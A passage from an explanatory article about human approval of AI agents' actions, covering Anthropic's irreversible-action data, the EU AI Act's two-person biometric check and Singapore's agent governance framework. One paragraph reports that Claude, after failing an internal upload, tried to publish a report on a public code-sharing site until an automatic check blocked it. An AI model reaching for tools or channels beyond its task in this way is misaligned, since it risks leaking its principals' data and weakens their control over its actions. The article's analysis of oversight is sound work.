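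Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action an agent takes. The company benefits from this position because its product runs faster without interruptions, but its later experiment supports the argument. There is a stronger case for requiring approval of only a few serious actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that rate were typical, people would have to approve eight of every 1,000 actions. However, almost half the sample came from software engineering, and an agent that sends emails and pays bills would need more checks. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

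### The EU's two-person check

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers certain systems that identify people biometrically, such as by their faces. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule will apply from December 2027, along with the other postponed duties for high-risk uses.

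Suppose a football stadium compares faces at the gate with photographs of banned fans. If one steward confirms 40% of false matches, requiring two stewards to confirm each match independently reduces that to 16%. But if each steward also rejects 10% of correct matches, together they will let in 19% of the banned fans whom the system recognised. The benefit shrinks if both stewards are looking at the same blurred photograph, because they will tend to make the same mistake.

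The Act's recital 73, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match. It allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. However, an operator who has just seen the software's match may find it hard to judge the faces independently.

The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the second check as disproportionate, according to the article's full text on Mishcon de Reya's site. Skipping the check can be justified, for example when only one officer is available during a search for a kidnapped child. But a false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation. London's police trusted their system's matches too much and would have benefited from a sceptical second opinion.

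### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's framework applies more of the military practices, but it is voluntary. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced that digital minister Josephine Teo launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

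IMDA accepts that people can't continuously supervise every agent at scale. It asks companies to choose significant points where an agent must wait for approval, to limit the agent's access, and to test it before and after release. It also asks them to audit approvers by tracking how quickly they respond and how often they reject or change an action. It warns that short response times and few rejections or changes may be a sign of rubber-stamping.

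They may also just mean that the agent is accurate. Planted errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, would be a better test, and a wholesaler could start cheaply with one fake invoice a week.

The evidence that the framework works is thin. Its examples come mostly from companies describing their own systems, some of which they also sell. Dayos reports that its agent saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the example doesn't include how often the agent makes mistakes or how many of them the audits catch.

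### When the purpose is open

Limits and tests suit an anti-ship missile because its purpose hardly changes, so testers can list the ships, decoys and weather it will probably meet. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model. Limits loose enough to allow everything people want from it will prevent very little, and good results on 1,000 test tasks may reveal little about a task nobody thought of. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant, can compile research, answer customers or repair software. IMDA warns companies against giving one such agent unrestricted access to everything.

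A deployer can often limit a model to one purpose, even if the provider can't. Bank of Singapore uses agents to read documents such as tax filings and property records and draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. The agents can't start work on their own or decide whether to accept the customer. Whatever else the underlying model can do, the bank only has to test it on these memos, perhaps using old cases for which the bank already knows the right answer.

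This works only if the deployer is willing to give up some of what makes the technology attractive. Stability Solutions, an American and Singaporean company, runs 26 agents across almost all its departments and lets them see as much information as possible, so they can warn engineers that a planned upgrade would disrupt a marketing campaign. An agent confined to one department might not know that. But nobody could write a complete list of what the 26 agents might do. The company was much stricter with an agent it built to talk to outsiders, giving it a selected set of data and having employees check incoming messages first.

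A fixed purpose also leaves open how the agent will achieve it. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check stopped it. The task was narrow and ordinary, but the agent had access to a website it didn't need. A deployer must therefore limit the agent's tools as well as its task. The deployer must also test the agent again when the provider supplies a new model, much as US forces must seek new approval for an autonomous weapon whose algorithms have changed substantially.

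Consumer chat has no deployer to do any of this. A provider could sell narrower products, such as a tutor that discusses only schoolwork, but many people want a chatbot because it will discuss anything. Even when a user starts with a definite purpose, as the woman with the bakery did, that purpose can change gradually without anyone having to approve the change.
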